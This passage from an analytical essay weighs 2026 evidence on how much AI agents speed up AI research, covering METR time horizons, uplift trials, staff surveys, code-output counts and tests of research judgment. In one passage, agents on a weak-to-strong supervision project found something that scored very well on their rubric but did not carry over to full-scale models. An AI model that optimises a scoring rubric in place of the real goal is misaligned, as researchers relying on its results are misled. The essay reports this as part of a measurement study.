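The most useful estimates come from an April 2026 Redwood Research post, in which Greenblatt's best guess was a labor uplift of about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. Greenblatt had low confidence in these figures, but thought that well-informed Anthropic employees would also put the uplift closer to 1.5 than to the 4 in the company's survey. Under the post's rough conversion, an uplift of 1.55 gives a progress multiplier of about 1.18, which is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt expected for 2026.

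By August, Greenblatt's private estimate of labor uplift had risen to 1.7, which converts to a progress multiplier of about 1.23. This small revision stayed within the expected range. METR's November report was a much bigger challenge, because a progress multiplier of 1.7 from AI alone would require a labor uplift of about 3.7.

Greenblatt had already said that a true uplift of 4 would shorten the forecast for coding automation by years. It would also have halved the median wait for AI to match people at AI research, from five years to two and a half. So this is a moderate view of how much AI was helping at the time, and Greenblatt would give it up if better measurements contradicted it.

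A small multiple today is also weak evidence about how large it can get. In the AI Futures Project's August model, AI could replace a company's human coders less than two years after coding uplift was only 2. Someone who expects the multiple to stay small needs a reason for its growth to stop, such as a shortage of experiment compute.

### Problems with the measurements

Many forecasts of fast progress rely on METR's time horizons. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that they are almost no evidence of how soon AI could replace knowledge workers. The original 170 tasks were much less messy than real work. A program could score all of them, none involved working with other agents, and few penalized a single mistake. METR also rated the longer tasks for messiness, and no model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of these tasks.

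Witkin also thinks the human times are too long. METR had about three successful attempts per task in the main set, mostly by people from its employees' professional networks. It paid them by the hour, with bonuses for speed. On real issues from METR's own codebase, the engineers who maintained the code were 5 to 18 times faster than the people hired for the comparison.

That gap has a limited effect on forecasts if it applies equally to every task. Dividing all horizons by 5 to 18 removes 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, so with a doubling time of four months, AI would reach any given horizon 9 to 17 months later. METR similarly argues that even a tenfold error in the levels would leave the trend intact.

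Witkin answers that the error is probably uneven. Experts may save much more time on long tasks than on short ones, in which case horizons have been growing more slowly than METR's graph shows. In ErnestScribbler's robustness check, the doubling time barely changed, but the errors tested were much smaller than a factor of 5 to 18. One reader's reply to Witkin also seems fair. The reader argued that the graph clearly contains some information, so critics should write down where they expect it to be misleading.

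*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) describes a problem that better tasks would not solve. A degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer, but no scale of AI capability has units like that. Suppose a model's time horizon starts at one hour and doubles every six months. It grows by 3 hours in the first year and by 12 in the second. Progress became four times as fast if we count hours, but did not speed up if we count doublings. We can't tell from the data which way of counting matches capability.

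The Epoch Capabilities Index has a subtler version of the same problem. It converts benchmark scores into distances between models by assuming that scores follow a particular S-shaped curve. On that curve, going from 27% to 50% on a typical test counts as one unit, and going from 50% to 88% counts as two. Other curves can fit the scores just as well and would space the models differently. Lewis considers this fairly minor. The greater worry is that people design new benchmarks around the models available at the time, so a change in the tests could look like a change in the pace of AI progress.

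This makes "twice as fast" less exact than it sounds. If a company's models used to gain 15 ECI points a year and now gain 30, progress has doubled only if the recent points represent as much improvement as the earlier ones. Some measures avoid this problem. Labor uplift compares two amounts of working time, and a forecast of when AI will replace human coders requires only a test of whether it has happened, not a capability scale. The objection is therefore a reason to be cautious about METR's estimate of a doubled pace, but not a reason to expect automation later.

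### What a doubled pace at Anthropic would rule out

METR's estimate is the hardest evidence to reconcile with a smaller and slower speedup. Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the evidence METR found most useful, and that METR was very uncertain when it credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration.

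A doubled pace is compatible with Erdil's position, since a company can double its pace without coming near a multiplier of 20. It is also compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about open-ended work. According to Salvaggio, METR's doubled pace refers to benchmark scores, and benchmarks mostly contain the checkable tasks on which Narayanan and Kapoor expect rapid gains. Narayanan is also right that handing tasks to AI need not speed up progress, but at Anthropic it apparently did.

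Naam's essay argues that there are no signs of acceleration, which would now be wrong, at least for Anthropic. The estimate of a weak feedback loop could still be right, because a pace can double and then level off.

Greenblatt's range of 1.15 to 1.3 does not fit a company whose pace has doubled unless AI accounts for only about a fifth to two-fifths of the acceleration. That is possible if extra experiment compute caused most of the speedup, as Tadepalli suspects. The range could also hold for the industry as a whole if other companies get less out of their agents than Anthropic does.

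The strictest form of the weak-links argument, in which no input can replace another, can be right only if the weak links are a fairly small part of research. If a third of AI progress comes from larger training runs, as Redwood Research's conversion assumes, an overall multiplier of 1.7 means that research on algorithms goes about 2.05 times as fast. Under the strict argument, agents must then have removed at least 51% of the time the research used to take, so human judgment and waiting for experiments can have taken up no more than about half of it. If they took up a fifth, research on algorithms could still reach five times its old pace, and AI progress as a whole about 3.7 times.

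## How reliably agents finish research tasks and what they leave to people

People who expect early automation and people who expect a small speedup disagree first about how much research agents can do. On tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, the best agents now succeed about half the time at work that would take a skilled person more than three working days. They are much less reliable on the tasks that researchers at AI companies give them, and a person still has to tell the good results from the bad ones.

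### Long tasks with checkable answers

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. An agent tries each task six times, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR then fits an S-shaped curve that relates the agent's chance of success to how long the task takes skilled people. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

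*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's measure, reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months for six years. Among later models, they doubled about every four months. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at 3.6 months and found horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks. Horizons grow about 3.3-fold a year at the seven-month rate and tenfold at the 3.6-month rate.

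METR needed harder tasks because its old ones had become too easy for models. In January, METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks, but only 31 took people eight hours or more. By May, it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. On coding and optimization tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

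If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months from 27 hours, they would reach a working month (about 170 hours) in September 2027 and a working year (about 2,000 hours) in fall 2028. Kokotajlo also requires a horizon of a working year for an Automated Coder, but at an 80% success rate, which agents would reach later.

In a September evaluation, METR (2026) found Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR was uncertain, but still thought the model unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. Anthropic could review and edit the summary of these findings before METR approved it.

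### What a 50% horizon leaves out

Someone who gives a 27-hour task to an agent with a 27-hour horizon should expect it to fail about half the time, and they can't tell whether it succeeded without checking. The problem gets worse when each step depends on the one before. If an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding at each of five steps, and the chances are independent, it completes all five only 3% of the time. To complete ten steps nine times out of ten, it needs to succeed at each one about 99% of the time. METR doesn't report horizons at 99% because measuring them would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

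Even the 80% horizon is hard to estimate precisely. According to a March note on modeling assumptions by METR (2026), the fitted curve is very sensitive to how models perform on very easy tasks. This tends to make the curve too flat, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. Other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. A full 35% reduction would lower the November figure from 27 hours to about 18.

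By contrast, ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. The uneven steps in difficulty that Fithian found occur mostly among tasks that take between 2 and 30 minutes. For longer tasks, each doubling of length adds roughly the same difficulty, so the objection is weaker for horizons measured in hours.

Failures also cluster on particular tasks. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A researcher who learns which tasks an agent always fails can stop assigning them to it. But retrying those tasks doesn't help much, which limits how far running many agents can make up for low reliability.

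### Success on real work

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which OpenAI published on November 18, 2026, has the best figures on real research. It estimates how often agents finished, without human intervention, the tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegated to them. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the rates for tasks that would take a person two to four hours and four to eight hours. Both rates rose a lot between March and October.

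The last two rows of this table are rough estimates from fitting the kind of curve METR uses to the two success rates, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths in the two ranges.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

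On this calculation, the 50% horizon on OpenAI's own work doubled about every five months, fairly close to METR's 3.6 months. The horizon itself is about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours. METR's human times come from people new to the task, and the engineers who maintained METR's own code were 5 to 18 times faster than such newcomers. Unfamiliarity alone could explain the whole gap, though messier tasks probably explain some of it.

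The 80% horizon hardly moved, and Naam bases much of the case against fast automation on this. Naam compares the 80% horizons at OpenAI and Google with those METR's trend would predict from the models' ECI scores. The predicted horizon is 33 times the real one for OpenAI's models and 41 times for Google's. For the whole frontier on September 1, the trend implied a horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's real horizon and 177 times Google's. The real 80% horizons are therefore about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

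Those very short horizons may be unreliable, because an 80% horizon of 16 minutes is extrapolated from tasks that take hours and depends on how flat the curve is. Naam discusses the objection that some tasks are impossible. If 15% of delegated tasks were impossible as stated, say because a file was missing, a perfect agent would score 85%. A curve fitted on the assumption that every sufficiently short task succeeds would then badly underestimate what the agent can do. The 50% figures are closer to the data, and they show agents improving quickly from a much lower level than METR's tests suggest.

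It is also unclear how much of the rise comes from better agents. OpenAI's mix of tasks changed, so the rise may reflect researchers learning what to delegate. But OpenAI also reported in September that agents were handling increasingly complex tasks, which could hide some of their improvement. The success charts in that earlier report left out uncertain outcomes, according to The Rundown AI. If 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, leaving out the unclear ones gives a success rate of 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

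Success rates also vary widely by type of work, which the averages don't show. Udinmwen (2026) reports in TechRadar that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model to produce answers). At that rate, engineers would still have to do most of the complex inference coding.

Anthropic's figures are higher, but they measure something different. The company reports a 76% success rate on its most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged whether each session had clearly succeeded without corrections, and Anthropic sorted tasks by how open-ended they were rather than by how long they would take a person. Anthropic also estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research in August, up from less than 1% six months earlier. According to The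 Rundown AI, "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude again provided some of the ratings.

Epoch AI applied a stricter standard in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, for which it tested six models, including the two at the top of its capability index, on real tasks from its own work (Hong, 2026). None did the tasks as well as Epoch expects of an employee.

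### How much time delegation saves

A success rate of 46% can be worth a lot or very little, depending on how much of a person's time each attempt takes. Suppose a task would take a researcher $T$ hours. Handing it to an agent costs $c$ hours, for writing the instructions and checking the result. The agent succeeds with probability $p$, and when it fails the researcher does the task from scratch. The researcher then spends $c + (1-p)T$ hours on average, so delegating saves

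$$pT - c$$

hours, and the researcher gets through such tasks faster by a factor of

$$\frac{T}{c + (1-p)T}$$

Delegating a three-hour task to an agent might take half an hour of instructions and checking, and the researcher still has to do the task if the agent fails. At OpenAI's March success rate of 23%, the researcher spends 0.5 + 0.77 × 3 = 2.81 hours on average, a speedup of only 1.07. At the October rate of 46%, the average falls to 2.12 hours and the speedup rises to 1.42. Doubling the success rate multiplied the time saved per task by nearly five, from 11 minutes to 53, because instructions and checking took up most of the time the agent saved in March.

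The table shows the speedup on a three-hour task for different amounts of human attention.

| Success rate | 15 minutes of attention | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 1.17 | 1.07 | 0.91 |
| 46% | 1.60 | 1.42 | 1.15 |
| 79% | 3.4 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 100% | 12 | 6 | 3 |

Delegation loses time when the success rate is below $c/T$, as in the top right corner. At high success rates, the time people spend specifying and checking work matters more than further gains in reliability. Even an agent that never fails gives a speedup of only 3 if a person spends an hour specifying each task and checking the result. So companies need agents that succeed more often and whose work people can trust with less checking.

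The formula undervalues failed attempts, which are often useful and may need only a short hint to succeed. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that, over the six months before September, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. If researchers could rescue half of the failures in the three-hour example with 30 minutes of help each, the speedup at a 46% success rate would rise from 1.42 to about 2.1.

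It is too generous in another way, because it assumes that people catch every failure. Suppose they miss one in ten, and each missed failure wastes 16 hours of later work before someone finds it and redoes the task. At a 46% success rate, 54% of attempts fail and 5.4% fail unnoticed, which wastes an average of 0.86 hours per task. That is almost all of the 0.88 hours that delegation had saved. Missed failures are a real danger in research because a faulty analysis can look just like a discovery.

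### Running several agents at once

The formula counts only the person's time, so it already allows for people doing other things while an agent works. But researchers at OpenAI usually run several agents. The Rundown AI reports that in October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, eleven times as much as before. Over two thirds of researchers had an average daily peak of four or more agents running at once.

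These hours measure agents' activity but are easily mistaken for output. When the figure was about three, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) described it as agents doing three days' work for every day a human researcher worked. eWeek points out that OpenAI had not shown that 3.1 times more agent runtime yields 3.1 times more science. An agent adds the same runtime whether it spends a night on a wrong approach or on solving the problem.

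Extra agents can be used to attempt the same task several times. If each agent had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of four would succeed 94% of the time. But if failures cluster as they did for GPT-5, with agents always succeeding on a third of tasks, always failing on a third and having even odds on the rest, also averaging 50%, at least one of four would succeed only 65% of the time.

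Whether running several agents in parallel is worthwhile depends on who has to find the correct answer. On the same three-hour task, one attempt with a 50% success rate gives a speedup of 1.5. Four attempts give 1.9 if a program can pick out the correct one. If the researcher needs another 15 minutes to check each additional attempt, the speedup falls to 1.3, which is worse than running one agent. Parallel agents therefore help most where answers are easy to check, which widens the gap in speedup between that kind of work and the rest.

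The other use is to try things that nobody would otherwise have had time for. If such an attempt fails, the researcher can drop it instead of redoing it. At a 46% success rate, half an hour of attention then yields an average of 1.4 hours' worth of finished work, nearly three times what the researcher could have done alone in that time. This probably explains much of the appeal of running many agents. But the extra work may not be very valuable, since people presumably did the most useful things first.

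Researchers quickly run out of attention in either case. At 5.7 workdays, agents produce about 46 hours of activity per researcher each day. If a typical job ran for three hours, there would be about 15 jobs, and spending half an hour on each would take 7.6 hours, leaving the researcher almost no time to think about what to try next.

### Review becomes the bottleneck

Code review is an example of this. A colleague normally reads an engineer's change for mistakes before the company merges it into its shared code. If each engineer spent an hour a day on review and agents then raised everyone's output eightfold, as they have at Anthropic, reading all the code with the same care would take each engineer eight hours a day. The company would have to merge less code, read it less carefully or let AI do some of the reading.

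When Anthropic ran its AI reviewer on old code changes, the reviewer caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Skilled engineers had missed all of these bugs. The test didn't include bugs that people had caught, so it doesn't show that the AI could replace human reviewers.

Removing a third of the bugs may also be too little to keep up with the growth in code. If each line is as likely as before to cause an incident, eight times as much code with a third of the bugs removed would still cause more than five times as many incidents. That assumption is disputed. In mid-2026, many at Anthropic thought agent-written code was about as good as code written by people, after being worse in late 2025, but not all staff agreed. The researchers OpenAI interviewed still complained of "AI slop".

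The best way around the bottleneck is to have a computer check the work. OpenAI's mathematics release of October 6 shows the difference this makes. It included formal versions of many proofs, which a program can verify line by line. But The Rundown AI notes that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day, after a sign error undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. The company also revised 14 others.

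Most results in AI research can't be checked with anything like a formal proof. Confirming that a new training method works requires replicating the result, often at a larger scale, which takes chips as well as people's attention. AI can take over more of the work of reviewing results, but only as fast as companies learn how far to trust it.

Anthropic also has far more new ideas, tools and projects than it can pursue, because its staff can now produce them so easily. Faster review would not help much, because someone has to decide which are worth the time. How much AI can help with that decision depends on how good its research judgment is.

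### Tests of research judgment

Anthropic has published three tests, each relying less on following instructions than the one before. In the simplest, Claude is given code that trains a small AI model and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview had reached a speedup of about 52 times. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

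This makes AI clearly better than people at one part of research, but the figure of 52 has little meaning outside the test because it depends on how slow the starting code was. Anthropic warns against reading it as a speedup of real training. The comparison also doesn't show how far a person would get in a week. Most importantly, the task requires no judgment about what to aim for, since Claude can try a change, time it and keep it if the code runs faster.

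The second test was the AI safety project on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents recovered 97%. If the gap ran from a score of 60 to a score of 80, the researchers would have reached 64.6 and the agents 79.4.

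The agents worked for 800 hours, perhaps ten times as long as the two people. That advantage is fair, since companies can run many agents at once. The more serious limitation is that the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The agents had found something that scored very well on the rubric they were given. Noticing that a good score won't carry over to the real problem is part of what researchers mean by taste, and the test did not require it.

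The third test comes closest to everyday judgment. Anthropic took real sessions in which its researchers used Claude to investigate an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing, and picked 129 moments when the researcher went in an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked each what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It chose the model's idea 51% of the time for Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

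Anthropic deliberately picked these moments because the person had chosen badly, so many alternatives would have looked good. It also tested 127 moments when the person's next move was already strong, and the models won only about 20% of those. At those two rates, a model would beat researchers more than half the time only if more than about two thirds of their decisions were bad, which seems unlikely for skilled people. The improvement over five months is probably real, but Mythos Preview was still more useful as a second opinion than as a replacement, and only for a researcher who could tell when to take its advice.

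METR's newer tests had similarly mixed results. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, which is part of its own work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the models' evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which involves telling good reasoning from bad.

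METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That is a large change for one year, even if borderline work isn't yet worth using. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models did badly on open-ended tasks. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on open-ended tasks to remain hard to establish.

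In the latest interviews from inside OpenAI, researchers criticized the agents' judgment and credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped to generate key insights about pretraining. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. These are impressions, and helping with an insight is much less than choosing a research program. But they are consistent with the other tests, in which AI's judgment is improving but still worse than that of good researchers.

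This makes it harder to argue that judgment will remain a human task through 2029. It is equally hard to justify a forecast that extends a year of improvement in a straight line, because the tests are new, small and often scored by AI.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The most useful missing number is the human time each delegated task takes. OpenAI has published success rates, but the speedup also depends on how long people spend writing instructions and checking and repairing results. A company could take a random sample of all its research tasks, including those nobody would think of giving to an agent, and track the same mix every few months. It could also have people recheck some accepted results to find out how many failures were wrongly accepted.

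In OpenAI's data, agents' odds of success (successes divided by failures) nearly tripled between March and October on tasks of two to four hours, and rose 3.6-fold on tasks of four to eight hours. If the odds keep growing at those rates, agents will complete 80% of both kinds of task unaided by about September 2027, and 95% by about the middle of 2028. This forecast can be tested, but it is crude because it rests on two data points and a changing mix of tasks.

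Even so, it fits the milder early view, in which something close to a Superhuman AI Researcher exists by the end of 2028, better than the view that one arrives in 2027. Companies are unlikely to prefer AI to their best researchers while it still fails a fifth of the tasks that take an afternoon. Success rates above 90% by summer 2027, with less checking per task, would be strong evidence for the faster forecast. If rates were still at 60% by then, the case for a small speedup would be much stronger.

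A fair test of research judgment would pick moments at random, rather than seek out moments when people made mistakes. A researcher and a model would each choose the next experiment, and the company would run both. The winner would be the choice that led to a larger gain in a full-scale model, and judges would not know who had proposed which experiment. The test would be slow and use a lot of compute, but a company that plans to let AI direct its research has good reason to run it first.

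## How much faster agents make researchers

The two sides also disagree about how much faster agents make the people who use them. Published figures range from slightly below 1x, meaning that AI slowed people down, to Ajeya Cotra's November estimate of 10x. The low figures come from controlled trials with software developers, while most of the high ones come from asking people or counting their output.

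### Trials with and without AI

METR ran its first trial between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed real tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (METR, 2026), although the developers thought it had made them about 20% faster.

That slowdown is weak evidence about today's agents, which are far better than the tools of early 2025. The developers were also fairly new to those tools. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *wunan's shortform* notes that most had used them for less than 50 hours, and that one who had used them for longer did well. The trial still matters because the developers were wrong about whether AI had helped them, even though they had just done the work.

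METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The table shows the results of both trials as uplifts.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Uplift | Confidence interval for the uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 0.84 | 0.72 to 0.98 |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 1.22 | 0.92 to 1.61 |
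| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 1.04 | 0.92 to 1.18 |

METR thinks the second trial's figures are probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably deterred others. Between 30% and 50% of participants kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

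Leaving out even a few such tasks can lower the measured uplift a lot. Suppose a developer has work that would take 40 hours without AI. AI makes 30 of those hours go 1.2 times faster and the other ten go ten times faster, so the work takes 26 hours and the true uplift is 1.54. If the developer keeps the tasks that AI speeds up tenfold out of the trial, METR measures only 1.2.

Developers who ran agents in the background also struggled to record how long each task took. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that this kind of trial is now unreliable. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* still calls the first trial the best evidence on developer productivity, but says nobody is likely to repeat it.

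### Comparing two models

METR's pilot of November 30, 2026 avoids these problems by giving everyone AI and the same task, so participants don't have to work by hand and can't hold back the tasks that suit AI best. People with Fable 5 took 4.4 hours of active work to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speedup of 1.8.

To turn this into an uplift over working without AI, we would need to know how much Opus 4.6 helped. If people without AI needed 12 hours to reach the same result, Fable 5's uplift on this task would be 12/4.4, or 2.7. If they needed 24 hours, it would be 5.5.

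The pilot used a single task, making a script run faster, which suits agents because a program can time every attempt. METR published it as a research note, which gets less review than its full reports. The 1.8 figure is therefore weak evidence about research as a whole. But it suggests that measurements of uplift go out of date quickly, and even METR's second trial began more than a year ago.

### What people say about their own work

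Surveys are cheaper than trials and easier to keep up to date. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics, how AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times faster. When METR asked about the change in the value of respondents' work, the median answers were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording.

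Two of the questions about value should have had matching answers. Someone who would need two months without AI to match last month's work should also say they would have produced half as much value without AI. The answers differed noticeably, which suggests that many people don't have a definite number in mind.

METR also examined the seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. A third seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR suspected this was a gain in speed or quantity rather than in value. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the misjudgments in the first trial.

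Respondents put the value uplift at 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and expected 2.5 in March 2027. AI's contribution (the uplift minus 1) therefore more than tripled in one year, but they expected it to grow by only 50% in the next. If that contribution instead doubled every five months, as Kokotajlo assumes for coding, the uplift would be about 6 by March 2027. People have often underestimated AI progress, so the respondents' forecast isn't strong evidence of a slowdown.

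The best-known survey figure comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 members of Anthropic's research teams. The median respondent reported a fourfold gain in output with Mythos Preview, counting only projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about what the question meant.

METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys think of the tasks they do now, many of which they would never have done by hand. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years, but Anthropic gives the project as an example of work that would not otherwise have happened. The fixes may therefore have been worth much less to the company than four years of an engineer's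 time.

The same week of work can give very different estimates of the speedup. In an invented example, a researcher's core work used to take 40 hours and now takes 25. The researcher spends the other 15 hours on extra tools and checks that would have taken 150 hours by hand, and each of those 150 hours is worth a fifth as much as an hour of core work.

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
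| How much longer would this week's tasks have taken without AI? | (40 + 150) / 40 | 4.75 |
| How much faster is the core work? | 40 / 25 | 1.6 |
| How much more value did the week produce? | (40 + 0.2 × 150) / 40 | 1.75 |

Someone in this position could honestly report a gain of more than four while labor uplift was below two.

### Greenblatt's case against a labor uplift of 4

Greenblatt doubts that the fourfold figure is a labor uplift, and the Redwood Research post lists other things that respondents could have meant. One is how much slower last week's work would have been without AI, which is the first question in the table. Another is how many times larger the company would have to be to get as much done without AI, which would be a larger number than the labor uplift because extra people help less than extra speed. A third is AI's share of the work. Even if AI does 90% of the work,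 the speedup may be less than tenfold, because people may still spend most of their day explaining tasks to agents and checking the results.

Anthropic's statements support these doubts. The company estimated that productivity uplift would have to be roughly ten times what it observed for AI to double the company's overall pace of progress. If its fourfold figure measures labor uplift, doubling the pace would take a labor uplift of about 40, while Greenblatt thinks about 5 would be enough. So either Anthropic has a very unusual view of how research speeds up, or the fourfold figure measures something other than labor uplift.

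This is a good argument against taking the survey figure literally, but much weaker support for Greenblatt's alternative of about 1.55, which is also a judgment rather than a measurement. Greenblatt wants AI companies to survey employees who understand the definitions and have thought about the question, even if that makes the sample less representative. METR also recommends asking managers or people who study productivity. Either approach would probably be better than a quick poll, but both still rely on people guessing what would have happened without AI.

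### When a survey makes AI look weaker

Surveys can also err in the other direction. Before its March poll, Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The company used their answers as its main evidence that the model could not automate AI research.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that this survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The most skeptical answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 1% had to give the same answer as someone who put it at 45%. Employees could also see from the survey's title that it concerned a safety threshold, and one table was labeled as covering capabilities Anthropic did not expect to see.

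Five people initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify, then reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected to Anthropic counting this person as a no.

METR agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind, but relied mostly on other evidence, including its own tests. It also argued that asking about full automation misses an important possibility, that AI could carry out all the experiments and make research much faster while people still choose the direction. A company that wants to know how close it is to that point needs to measure uplift as well as test whether AI can replace someone.

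### What eight times as much code implies

Measuring productivity by the amount of code written avoids asking people to imagine working without AI. But Anthropic says the eightfold rise in its code output per person almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because counting code measures quantity rather than quality.

Kwa nevertheless shows that the figure says a surprising amount about labor uplift. In the simplest version of the calculation, if coding took a share $\beta$ of researchers' time before AI and code output has risen $M$-fold, then

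$$U = M^{\beta}$$

If coding is half the work and AI speeds up only coding, the labor uplift $U$ is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

Kwa's estimate of labor uplift hardly depends on how easily coding can substitute for other work. It is about 2.8 if coding has become 23 times faster and people now spend little time on it, and 3.1 if coding has become 4.2 times faster and takes up nearly all their time.

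The share of time that people used to spend coding and the amount of padding in the extra code both matter much more. Kwa estimates very roughly, from data in METR's first trial, that AI makes code 1.83 times as long for the same functionality. This would reduce the increase from eightfold to about 4.4-fold.

| Share of time spent coding before AI | Labor uplift if useful code rose 8-fold | Labor uplift if it rose 4.4-fold |
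|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| 70% | 4.3 | 2.8 |

Padding probably can't explain most of the increase. Code output per person was already 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI wrote most of the code, and rose to 5.8 times and then 8 times that level in the next two quarters. The newer models don't seem much wordier to Kwa than the previous ones.

AI also probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code. Allowing for this lowers Kwa's estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. If AI also makes the rest of the work 1.3 times faster, the simple estimate rises from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa's central guess is a labor uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, though others at METR disagree.

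The biggest weakness is still the assumption that people divide their time sensibly, because a count of lines of code includes code for tools that nobody needs as well as code for research.

### OpenAI's activity counts

OpenAI publishes a wider range of counts, including the 3.1 agent workdays that its research organization used for every human workday in mid-August 2026. These workdays measure runtime rather than output, but they can be converted very roughly into labor uplift. If an hour of agent time is worth an hour of work by an extra employee, each researcher has the help of 3.1 additional people, which multiplies the workforce by 4.1. If speed also grows with the square root of headcount, as the AI Futures Project assumes for coding, this is equivalent to people working twice as fast. At October's 5.7 agent workdays, they would be working 2.6 times as fast. If an agent hour is worth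 only half as much, the figures fall to 1.6 and 2.0. Nobody knows how much an agent hour is worth, but under these assumptions even large amounts of agent activity are compatible with a labor uplift of about 2.

According to Kahn, OpenAI's researchers are also contributing code faster, and in mid-August they ran more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. The number of experiments is a better measure of research progress than the number of lines of code. But researchers can also run more experiments because each one is smaller or because the company has bought more chips, and some of the extra experiments may not have been worth running.

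Some teams have also stopped holding office hours to help researchers with technical problems, because agents now do much of that work. This small change suggests that agents save time for both the people who gave this help and those who needed it.

OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than its counts of code and experiments, because research has many other potential bottlenecks. Its November report covers lines of code and how researchers allocate their time, so OpenAI has most of the data it needs to repeat Kwa's calculation with real figures for how people's time has shifted.

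### A range for late 2026

Much of the disagreement disappears when we compare estimates of the same kind of uplift from similar periods. METR's second trial measured coding uplift in late 2025, mostly among people who were willing to work without AI. Greenblatt's and Kwa's estimates are the most useful because both concern labor uplift in 2026. Both need updating because Kwa's 2.5 describes spring and Greenblatt's latest estimate of 1.7 dates from August.

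Greenblatt's estimate of AI's contribution rose from 0.55 in April to 0.7 in August, and at that rate it would double in about a year. Kokotajlo's doubling time of five months is a reasonable fast case. The table extends both estimates to early December at each rate.

| Starting estimate | Uplift if AI's contribution doubles every 12 months | Uplift if it doubles every 5 months |
|---|---|---|
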